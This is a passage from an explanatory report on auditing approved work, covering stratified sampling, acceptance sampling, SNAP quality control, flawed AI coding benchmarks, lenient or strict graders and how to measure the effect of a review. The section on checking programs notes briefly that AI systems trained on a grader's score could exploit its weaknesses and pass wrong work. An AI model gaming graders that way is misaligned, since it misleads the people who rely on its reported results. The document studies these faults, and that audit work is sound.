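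| Equal | 150 | 150 | 0.77 points | 2.4 points |
| Neyman | 225 | 75 | 0.69 points | 3.5 points |

Neyman allocation gives the best estimate of the overall rate, though not by much. Equal allocation matches proportional allocation on that estimate here and gives a far better one for the complex items, so it would suit a team that mainly wants to know about those items.

Equal allocation does badly when some groups are tiny. Choi and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a simulation based on a multiple-choice test of up to 8,000 questions with known answers. They grouped the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the model's stated confidence, then repeatedly drew small samples and compared each estimate of the model's accuracy with the true figure of 80.54%.

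With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation and 2.46 under proportional allocation. Most answers fell into a few confidence groups, so equal allocation put much of the sample in groups that hardly affected the total. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than not grouping the answers at all.

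The model's stated confidence was often wrong, but this did not bias the estimates, because the auditors sampled at random within each group. The groups only determined how the auditors divided their checks. A team could therefore group its own work by a rough indicator of risk, such as document length or an AI tool's confidence score.

Neyman allocation reduced the typical error in the simulation only slightly further, to 2.41 points, even using the true error rates, which a real team doesn't know. A team can estimate those rates with a small pilot audit. Choi and colleagues audit 10 items from each group and use the results to allocate the rest of the sample.

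A team should not skip a group just because the pilot found no defects in it. To avoid this, Choi and colleagues adjust a pilot rate of 0% or 100% slightly away from that extreme, while Farahat uses the rule-of-three limit. Pooling the pilot items with the later ones can bias the final estimate when the pilot determined how many later items to take. Choi and colleagues instead treat the pilot items as known and use the second sample to estimate only the items that the pilot did not cover. For most teams, proportional allocation is a reasonable default, with a minimum number of items from any group whose own escape rate matters.

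### An audit of 100 accepted medical claims

The cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues shows how much the weighting can matter. GPT-5.4 wrote answers to clinical questions, and a smaller language model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines and accepted or rejected it.

To find out how many accepted claims were wrong, Masimov and colleagues sampled 300 and asked GPT-5.4 to judge them again. It disagreed with 11 of the acceptances. One of the authors, a practising internist, then reviewed all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

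| Group | Claims among the 300 | Claims the expert reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge disagreed | 11 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |
| Second judge agreed | 289 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 5 | 3.2% (weighted) |

The expert found 5 errors in 100 claims, but 5% is the wrong figure to report. Disputed claims made up 11% of the claims the expert reviewed and only 3.7% of the 300. The correct estimate gives each group its true weight:

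(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%

The raw error rate depends on how the researchers divided the expert's time. If the expert had reviewed the 11 disputed claims and only 11 of the others, the raw rate would have been about 15% on average, even with accepted claims of the same quality. The weighted estimate would still have been 3.2% on average, but less precise. Masimov and colleagues write that pooling the groups would overstate the error rate roughly threefold, but by their own figures the factor is about 1.6.

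The 95% interval for the weighted estimate is 0.7% to 6.7%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the undisputed claims, where each error the expert found represents more than three claims. One more or one fewer such error would have moved the estimate by about 1.1 percentage points. Two of the five errors were the same wrong heart-rate threshold in different answers, so the sample holds somewhat less independent evidence than its size suggests. A second expert might have judged some claims differently.

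Claims the two models disagreed on were wrong about 12 times as often as the others, so disagreement was a useful warning sign. But a team that reviewed only the disputed claims would have missed most of the errors, because the 289 undisputed claims probably contained six or seven, compared with three among the disputed ones.

The study also reports enough data to estimate a rough catch rate. The checker rejected 606 claims, and a manual audit of all of them found 284 real errors. Applying the 3.2% estimate to the 14,274 accepted claims gives about 452 errors that the checker missed. The catch rate is therefore around 39%, with a range of 23% to 75% based on the interval for missed errors. This is approximate, partly because the auditors judged rejected claims against the guideline text and accepted ones by clinical correctness. The escape rate is still low because only about 5% of all the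 claims were wrong.

### What acceptance sampling guarantees

Engineers at the Bell System, which ran most of the US telephone network, faced a similar problem a century ago when they had to decide whether to accept batches of parts without inspecting every piece. Dodge and Romig described an economical method, now called acceptance sampling, in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) and published ready-made sampling plans in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941).

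One of the 1941 plans is for batches of 1,000 pieces, where the buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch that is 3% defective. Inspectors examine 170 pieces at random and accept the batch if they find no more than two defects. Otherwise they inspect all the remaining pieces and repair or replace every defective one.

A smaller sample can require more inspections overall. Inspecting 75 pieces and allowing no defects gives the same protection against bad batches as the plan with 170 pieces. But if the factory's usual defect rate is 0.45%, the 75-piece plan fails 29% of ordinary batches, and each failed batch must be inspected in full. It requires 340 inspections per batch on average, compared with 205 for the 170-piece plan.

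The 10% limit, which Dodge and Romig call the consumer's risk, is the chance that a bad batch gets through. It does not mean that 90% of accepted batches are less than 3% defective. If every incoming batch were exactly 3% defective, one in ten would pass the sample, and those would still be about 3% defective.

Bell's engineers added another guarantee in 1927, the average outgoing quality limit. This is the highest long-run average share of defective pieces left after inspection, whatever the quality of the incoming batches. For the plan with 170 pieces, the limit is about 0.7%, reached when about 1.3% of incoming pieces are defective. The share is lower for better batches because they have fewer defects to let through, and for worse ones because they usually fail the sample and get a full inspection.

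That limit depends on what the team does with the batches that fail. If the team records the audit results but doesn't act on them, the limit doesn't apply. The calculation also assumes that inspectors catch every defect, but in See's experiment with nuclear weapons parts, inspectors missed 15% of the defective ones.

Deciding to accept a batch also doesn't measure its quality. Dodge and Romig point out that their plans do not use the number of defects in the sample to estimate the quality of the batch, and *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction. A team can use one random sample both to make the decision and to measure quality, but it should calculate the escape rate and its interval separately from the decision.

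A team could apply acceptance sampling to AI-produced work by treating each week's output as a batch. Dodge and Romig advise against combining pieces made under different conditions, so if the team switches to a new model on Wednesday, it should split that week's work into two batches.

### Repeated audits in the US food-aid programme

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, relies on regular audits of this kind. State agencies decide who is eligible and how much each household receives. Each state draws a random sample of participating households every month, according to Chohlas-Wood's *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026). Auditors re-examine the case files, interview the participants again and collect new information to work out the correct payment. This can reveal errors that rereading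 the original file would not, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

A payment counts as an error if it differs from the correct amount by more than a tolerance, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year. The payment error rate is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a percentage of all benefits paid. Measuring errors in dollars gives a large mistake more weight than a small one. The USDA, which runs the programme, put the national rate at 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year (USDA, 2026).

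SNAP also audits refusals. The federal regulation *Scope and purpose* (eCFR) requires states to sample households whose benefits they denied, suspended or ended, as well as those receiving benefits. Auditors determine whether each denial, suspension or termination was correct (eCFR, *Review of negative cases*). An audit of payments alone would miss eligible households that the state had wrongly turned away.

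The required sample size levels off as the number of cases grows. One option in the eCFR sets a minimum of 300 participating households a year for states with fewer than 12,942 cases in an average month. The minimum rises to 1,020 at 60,000 cases and stays there for larger caseloads.

According to the eCFR, federal reviewers re-examine a subsample of the cases that each state has audited. This is a sensible precaution because states carry out the first audit themselves and, from October 2027, will have to pay part of their benefit costs if their payment error rate is 6% or more.

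Some states also have an experienced worker check selected cases before payment. That check is the review step, and the later quality control is the audit. The payment error rate therefore measures the error that remains after any such check, but not how much the check reduced it. Chohlas-Wood describes one state that projected a reduction of about 25% from such checks. The projection relied on historical cases and estimates of which errors reviewers could correct, so it is not a measured effect.

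## What audits of approved work have found

Much of the published evidence about approved work comes from AI benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. A benchmark involves two kinds of approval. First, people approve each task as fair, meaning that a capable system could solve it from the information given and that a correct solution would pass. Then an automated grader (a test suite, a checking program or a language model) passes or fails each submission. If people approve an unfair task, the grader may wrongly pass or fail every system that attempts it.

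### The screening of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems. Each task gives the system a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before the fix. The system submits a change without seeing the tests that will grade it. The change must pass all of them, including some that check that the problem is gone and others that check that the rest of the software still works.

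The projects' developers wrote the first kind of test to check one particular fix, so these tests can reject other valid solutions. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the bug report described a setting that the software ignored. The test required a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion that the AI system could not see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove SWE-bench tasks with vague descriptions or tests that reject valid solutions. For each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, three software developers from a pool of 93 separately rated both faults on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

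OpenAI accepted that this rule would discard some sound tasks because it wanted to be confident in the others. But the developers had no scale for rating the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions, and could report it only in a free-text comment.

### Two later estimates of the flawed share

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5% to 10% of the approved tasks were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of five top-scoring systems had solved, examined 40 by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 unsolved tasks gave an estimate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and also applying it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%.

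Brand and Denain judged the tasks strictly to get an upper bound, but their calculation assumes that tasks most systems can solve are sound. Their sample of 40 is also small, so the 95% interval around 35% runs from 22% to 50%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports far more faults. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

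In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description omitted. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems together. The task described only one, but its tests checked all three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

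The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tasks are likely to be overrepresented. The later engineers judged 82 tasks defective, which is at least 16.4% of the full 500, since they did not examine the other 362. Even this minimum exceeds the top of Brand and Denain's range. The original screening had passed fewer than a third of the tasks it considered, so even a review that rejects most submissions can have a high escape rate.

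Models can also solve unfair tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which suggests that its training data included Django's release notes. Brand and Denain, like OpenAI, looked for unfair tasks among those that models failed, so both methods would miss unfair tasks that models solve from memory.

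OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, since OpenAI competes on the benchmark and contamination can make its rivals look better. Anyone can check OpenAI's worked examples against the public code, but the overall rate depends on the judgement of engineers working with OpenAI.

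### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and AI models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways.

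In the first review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, repeating the investigation several times for each task, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

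The faults fell into four main categories.

| Fault | Likely effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, which enforce details the instructions do not specify | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified instructions, which omit something the tests require | Reasonable work fails |
| Low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |
| Misleading instructions, which point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Work that follows the instructions fails |

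The engineers and the agents chose overlapping categories in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers selected as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Failed attempts are also less likely to reveal this fault than any other, because low-coverage tests let wrong work pass.

Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so OpenAI's estimate in effect counts them all as sound. If one in ten of them were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. Reviewing a random sample of them would have tested the filter with little work. If 100 sampled tasks had all been sound, that would have limited the broken share of the unflagged group to about 3%.

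The engineers may also have been too ready to find fault, because they saw only flagged tasks. None of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as its most common label. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers found fault with those.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no one should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include the audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is particularly useful to people choosing between systems because it shows whether the ranking depends on the doubtful tasks.

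### Solutions that passed every test

Even on a fair task, a grader can pass a wrong solution. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, measured how often this happened with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that passed all the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each of these solutions, a language model tried to write an extra test that the solution would fail and the original human fix would pass. It succeeded for 134 of them, or 31.5% of the approved solutions. (Ma and colleagues give the figure as 26.8%, but that is the fall in the pass rate across all 500 tasks, from 85.0% to 58.2%.)

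Each of those 134 verdicts is backed by a runnable test, which is stronger evidence than a reader's opinion. But the test shows only that the solution and the human fix behave differently on some input. If the problem report didn't specify that behaviour, the owner might accept either, and the extra test would itself be too strict. The true share of defective solutions could therefore be lower than 31.5%. It could also be higher, because some differences may have gone undetected.

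Opus 4.8 passed at least seven of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's earlier audit found faulty, since it passed 425 tasks and removing those 82 leaves only 418. The model may have reproduced original fixes from its training data, or the audit's engineers may have wrongly marked some solvable tasks as faulty.

Ma and colleagues also wrote a specification of each task's required behaviour for formal checking. When they gave Opus 4.8 these specifications, its average pass rate on the hidden tests rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. Telling it only which functions and files to change raised the rate to 88.2%, so most of the gain came from other information in the specifications. Ma and colleagues could consult both the tests and the human fix when writing the specifications, so the gain fits OpenAI's finding that many task descriptions leave out something the tests require.

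With a formal specification, requiring solutions to pass verification as well as the tests lowered the pass rate by only 0.9 points. When Opus 4.8 received the requirements in structured English instead, 97.8% of its solutions passed the tests, but only 80.0% also passed a search for differences from the human fix. The two checks are not quite equivalent, because verification accepts any behaviour that the specification permits, while the search can count any departure from the human fix as an error.

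These results come from one model working on one set of Python tasks. According to Brand and Denain, almost half of the tasks come from Django, and an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. Larger changes can include more behaviour that no test covers, and a company's own tests may be better or worse than these. The 31.5% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of another team's escape rate, but a team can use the same method wherever it has a trusted answer for comparison, such as the output of an old system that new code will replace.

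### Checking programs that accept wrong work

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited existing checking programs, which grade completed tasks. They were building a tool that writes such programs and needed to know which of the existing programs' verdicts they could treat as correct. Their most detailed audit covered 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a difficult benchmark that includes data analysis, finance and scientific computing. Each task has its own checking program, and the programs total about 43,000 lines of code.

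A language model read the code and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model, instructed to reject anything doubtful, tried to refute each one, and 158 remained. The researchers turned 70 of these into example submissions and ran them through the real checking programs. The runs confirmed 36 faults and refuted two. Another 31 were inconclusive because even the official solution did not get full marks on the researchers' system, and one failed to run.

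The 36 confirmed faults affected 27 of the 82 tasks, or 33%. The total rises to 62 tasks, or 76%, if it includes suspected faults that the second model did not reject but no one tested by execution. The lower figure is better supported, but the other 55 tasks may also have faults.

One checking program compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to a submission that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another accepted a survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times. Other programs were too strict, including one that gave zero for standard commands to SLURM, which schedules jobs on computing clusters. Of the 158 surviving findings, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. The rest included missing checks, crashes and inconsistent results.

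Zhang and colleagues also tested graders from five other benchmarks by running submissions whose correctness they already knew.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Faults confirmed by running submissions |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 accepted work with a missing or wrong step; on 24 others, a check of the final database could not tell correct work from no work |
| DeepSWE (software) | 106 | 36 gave full marks to the correct change with one block removed |
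| MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) | 500 | 72 gave different verdicts on identical input; 47 rejected a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 33 | 6 accepted a defective output |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 accepted a defective output |

The last two rows leave out tasks that the researchers could not test, usually because the official solution failed on their system. Zhang and colleagues' summary includes all 66 and 70 tasks, which makes the fault rates look lower than they were among the tasks tested.

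These figures are shares of graders with a known weakness, not escape rates, which would require a random sample of the submissions that the graders passed in actual use. For Agents' Last Exam, the researchers wrote submissions to exploit weaknesses they had found in the code. For the other five benchmarks, they mostly altered correct solutions or answers in simple ways, such as removing a step. Some of the weaknesses may never matter, because no real system makes the mistake that exposes them. Others could affect many submissions, especially if developers train an AI system to maximise its score from the same grader.

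### Correct work that graders fail

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error, attempts wrongly marked as failures. They audited 150 failed attempts by AI agents that operate websites and desktop software, taken from the public records of five benchmarks. They judged 23 of the failure verdicts to be wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these cases the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it, and in the other seven the task itself was broken. Another five attempts had too little evidence on record to decide.

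In one case, a grader failed an agent that had correctly listed the five books the task asked for. Another task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery information. Several attempts at open-web tasks failed because search engines were not working or required proof that the user was human.

The error rate varied between benchmarks, from about 22% of failures on WebArena and AssistantBench to none of 24 on WorkArena. Finding no errors in 24 failures is still consistent with an error rate of up to 12%. Dong and colleagues chose how many attempts to include from each benchmark, and a different mix would change the overall error rate of 15.3%.

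Dong and colleagues measured the share of rejected items that were sound, which is different from the false rejection rate, the share of sound items that the grader rejected. The table shows how the two can differ for 1,000 attempts if 10.7% of rejected attempts are correct, as in the audit, and every accepted attempt is correct.

| Attempts that pass | Attempts that fail | Correct work among the failures | False rejection rate |
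|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 600 | 64 | 14% |
| 100 | 900 | 96 | 49% |

A weak agent produces little correct work, so the same rate of grading errors among its failures means the grader rejects a much larger share of its correct work. The audit also cannot show whether the benchmarks underestimate the agents overall, because Dong and colleagues examined only failures. Wrong passes could equal or outnumber the wrong failures.

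### Errors in the audits themselves

Auditors looking at the same items can reach quite different totals. In the computer-use audit, two language models and two groups of people judged the same 104 attempts. The models considered 7.7% and 13.5% of the failure verdicts wrong, and the human groups considered 13.5% and 20.2% wrong. These attempts were harder than average because they included every case on which the models had disagreed. Still, a team that hired only the second human group could have reported a rate more than twice as high as a team that used only the first model.

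What auditors find also depends on the evidence they see. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the records, one model's count of correct work that the grader had rejected fell from 14 to 8, and the other's fell from 10 to 6. Auditors who read only a text log would have overestimated the graders' reliability.

Audit software can fail without any visible sign. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds of failure in their own work. They altered the questions in five safety benchmarks to see whether two language models' scores changed as they should. Formatting changes, for example, should normally make little difference.

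On two benchmarks, a formatting change never reached the scoring program, which built its own version of each question. Formatting would therefore have appeared to have no effect on the models. A check on a different part of the software had suggested that nearly all the changes were getting through. In another case, the software could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong.

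While repairing the formatting problem, Li and colleagues introduced a new error. The scoring program used only the words the model rated most likely, and the words it was supposed to compare could fall outside that list. When they did, the measured effects of some changes became exactly zero. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the underlying probabilities after a rerun. Their case study is too small to show how common such failures are, but it shows that a plausible result does not establish that an audit worked.

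A team can test an audit on cases with known answers before relying on it. Zhang and colleagues gave their language-model auditor one correct checking program and one with a deliberate fault. The auditor reported no problems in the first and found the fault in the second. Two cases are too few to estimate an auditor's error rates, but they can reveal an audit that flags everything or nothing. A team should repeat the test whenever it changes the audit software, because a repair can break something that worked.

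## Designing a comparison between reviewed and unreviewed work

If an audit finds that 3% of approved items are defective, the review may have cut the rate from 12%, or the rate may already have been 3% before the review. To find out which, a team has to compare reviewed work with unreviewed work of the same kind.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a measure of this kind for AI assistance. Auditors examine the final work from two workflows without knowing which is which, and the researcher subtracts one defect rate from the other. The same subtraction works for a review step:

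effect of review = defect rate of final work with review − defect rate of final work without it

A negative result means the review reduced defects. Both sets of work should go through every later stage, such as automated tests, before the auditors examine them.

The team also has to decide what would replace the review. An author who spends another hour on a draft because of a reviewer's comments might have found the same faults in an hour alone. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned experiment that separates the effect of feedback from the effect of extra time. Fifty students will each write and lock an assessment, then either receive AI feedback on it or continue unaided for the same length of time.

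Another option is to spend the review budget on a better author. In one of Lijo's experiments, an AI reviewer checked every figure in 20 financial briefs written by a cheaper model and corrected nothing, because the drafts were already right. This cost 2.2 times as much as having the reviewer's model write the briefs itself.

| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind scoring of each item before and after review | What the review changed, for better or worse | Misses any effect on how carefully authors work |
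| Random assignment to review or no review | The average effect on final defects | Needs many items, and the groups can influence each other |
| Review carried out but not acted on | What the reviewer would have rejected | Does not test the repairs |
| Staggered introduction or removal across teams | The effect on whole teams, including authors' habits | Other changes may happen at the same time |
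| Regression on historical records | Whether reviewed work had fewer defects | People chose what to review |

### Scoring each item before and after review

For this design, the team saves the version the author submitted and the version people eventually used. Auditors then score the versions in shuffled order, without knowing which are which. The two versions of an item should go to different auditors, because someone who sees both can often guess which came later.

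Suppose authors submit 1,000 items, of which 50 are defective. The reviewer rejects 35 of the defective items, a respectable 70%, but also rejects 95 of the 950 sound ones. The authors revise every rejected item. They repair 28 of the 35 defective items, but they also break 19 of the 95 sound ones while responding to mistaken objections.

| | Sound after review | Defective after review |
|---|---|---|
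| Sound before review | 931 | 19 |
| Defective before review | 28 | 22 |

The final work contains 41 defective items: 15 that the reviewer missed, seven with failed repairs and 19 that were sound before the review. The defect rate has fallen only from 5.0% to 4.1%. In general:

defects after review = defects before review − defects removed + defects introduced

This equation leaves out the work wasted when reviewers reject sound items. In the example, 95 of the 130 revisions were unnecessary. If the team discarded rejected items instead of revising them, the review would introduce no defects, but the team would lose 95 sound items.

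The same reviewer would make cleaner work worse. With 20 defective items in 1,000 and the same error rates, the review would remove about 11 defects and introduce about 20, leaving 28. The break-even point is a starting defect rate of about 3.4%. Below that, the reviewer sees so much sound work that mistaken objections add more defects than the review removes.

Reviewers raise mistaken objections often enough to matter. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. They considered 92.3% of the top-rated human reviewers' criticisms factually correct, and the figures for three AI reviewers were 6 to 10 percentage points lower. The damage from a wrong criticism depends on how readily authors act on it.

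Before-and-after scoring can require little auditing, because only items that changed during review can affect the result. In the example, the team could find the net effect on all 1,000 items by auditing both versions of the 130 revised ones. The team should still mix in some unchanged items to keep the auditors blind.

The weakness of this design is that the "before" version comes from an author who expected a review. Someone who knows a colleague will check the figures may submit a rougher draft than they would otherwise have released. The measured improvement would then include the removal of defects that the review itself had encouraged.

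### Randomly assigning items to review

The team uses a random number to assign each eligible item to review or no review, which makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. Both groups then go through the rest of the process, and auditors examine the final versions without knowing which items were reviewed.

If the team assigns items to the reviewed and unreviewed groups after authors submit them, and authors don't know in advance which items will be reviewed, the comparison measures the effect of the reviewer's work. If authors know the assignment before they start, the comparison also measures any resulting change in how carefully they work.

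Every item should stay in its assigned group for the analysis, even if the review never took place. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. Reviewers under pressure might skip urgent items, and dropping those from the reviewed group alone would leave it with fewer urgent items than the unreviewed group.

A randomised comparison measures the net effect of a review, but not how many items it repaired and how many it broke. If 4% of unreviewed items and 2% of reviewed ones are defective, the review may have repaired 2% of items and broken none, or repaired 4% and broken another 2%. Lijo describes the same limit for AI tools that save time. In data from 246 software tasks, each done either with or without AI, the share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. A team can count repaired and broken items separately by also saving the submitted version of each reviewed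 item and scoring the item before and after review.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of an AI check on clinicians' notes at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. The software read each patient's record during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians could ignore its advice. The trial randomised 103 clinicians rather than individual patients, because a clinician who learned from an alert about one patient would apply the lesson to the next.

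A configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the AI check, and 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups. Clinicians in the same building could also discuss cases. Such mixing makes the groups more alike and tends to hide a real effect.

The audit also has to use evidence that the review can't directly alter. In an earlier study at Penda, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI check (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The physicians worked from the clinicians' notes, and the check also flagged gaps in those notes, so some of the measured improvement could be better record-keeping. For their main outcome, Agweyu and colleagues instead had research assistants phone patients three and 14 days later, without knowing which group the patients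 were in. Two physicians then judged each reported problem.

### How many items the comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of items needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the defect rate without review and p₂ is the rate with review. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a fall from 4% to 2%, the team needs 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 items in each group.

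| Defect rate without review | Defect rate with review | Items needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,320 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |

Detecting a small effect on work that already has few errors takes a large sample. Detecting the fall from 5.0% to 4.1% in the earlier example would take about 8,400 items in each group.

A paired design, which scores each item before and after review, needs far fewer items than an unpaired one because it removes differences between items from the comparison. Detecting a fall in the defect rate from 4% to 2% takes about 390 items if the review introduces no defects, or about 780 if it repairs 3% of items and breaks 1%. But a paired design has the limitation described above, that authors expected a review.

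Stratification helps a randomised comparison most when a small group of items contains most of the defects. Suppose a fifth of the items are complex, with a 16% defect rate, and the rest are routine, with a 1% rate, which gives 4% overall. Suppose also that review halves both rates. Randomising separately within the complex and routine items, in their natural proportions, reduces the required sample only from 1,140 to 1,050 items per group. If the team takes half of its sample from the complex items and reweights the results, it needs about 700 per group.

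Assigning whole people or teams has the opposite effect. Items from the same author tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of items per author and ρ measures how alike one author's items are, from 0 to 1. Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1% and assumed a design effect of 1.5. With about 90 patients per clinician, that corresponds to a ρ of only 0.006. The basic formula gives 4,640 patients in total. Allowing for clustering and a 10% loss to follow-up raises this to about 7,700, and the team aimed for 9,000.

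Even that sample was too small to detect the smaller effects that seem plausible after the trial. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes a co-author's estimate that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A team with a few hundred items a month should first calculate how many it needs, because a comparison that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one.

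The analysis also has to allow for clustering by worker. Lijo simulated studies with 16 workers who each did 15 tasks. When the 95% confidence intervals were calculated as if the tasks were independent, they contained the true effect only 88% of the time. Intervals from a method that repeatedly left out one worker and recalculated the result contained it 95% of the time.

### Running the review without acting on it

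In this design, often called shadow mode, the reviewer records a decision on every item, but the work goes ahead regardless. The team can then see what happens to the items the reviewer would have rejected, which it normally never learns. It can calculate the catch rate and the false rejection rate from items that people used unchanged.

Korom and colleagues ran the AI check in shadow mode for their comparison group, generating alerts but hiding them from clinicians. During the first month, visits ended with an unresolved red alert almost as often when clinicians could see the alerts as when they couldn't. The alerts were generally of high quality, so the software was finding problems but clinicians often weren't acting on them. Penda responded with coaching and individual feedback. Without the hidden alerts for comparison, managers might have blamed the software.

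Shadow mode does not show whether authors would have repaired the rejected items correctly. Human reviewers may also take less care when they know their decisions have no effect, although automated reviewers do not have this problem.

Teams can use saved work to compare several review policies at once. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took AI systems' completed audits of patient records and considered rules for sending the less confident ones to a person. Because the review would come after the AI had finished, they could apply every rule to the same saved audits. This doesn't work if a reviewer steps in partway through a task, because the intervention changes what the AI does next.

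Such a replay often requires assuming how well people would handle the cases sent to them. A single success rate may be too optimistic, since those cases are often the hardest. Chatrath and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest success rate at which the policy would still meet its target. The team can later compare that rate with the results of real reviews.

### Introducing or removing review in stages

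When an organization can't assign individual items to be reviewed or not, it may be able to start or stop review at different times in different teams. The usual analysis is difference-in-differences. Suppose one team's defect rate falls from 6% to 4% after it introduces review, while the rate in teams still waiting falls from 5% to 4%. The estimated effect is a fall of one percentage point, because the first team would probably have improved by one point anyway.

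He and colleagues used this method to study how AI tools affected developers' output. They compared each developer's output with that developer's output in earlier months, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. They avoided comparing adopters directly with non-adopters because the two groups already differed before anyone adopted the tools.

The method assumes that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the change. This assumption fails if teams introduce review in response to a bad month, because defects would probably have fallen back towards normal anyway. Randomizing the order in which teams introduce review avoids the problem, though the result will still be imprecise with only a handful of teams.

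Voluntary adoption weakens the comparison. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a new system at Meta for authors to review their own code changes. It reports how many people used the system but does not estimate its effect, because early users had opted in.

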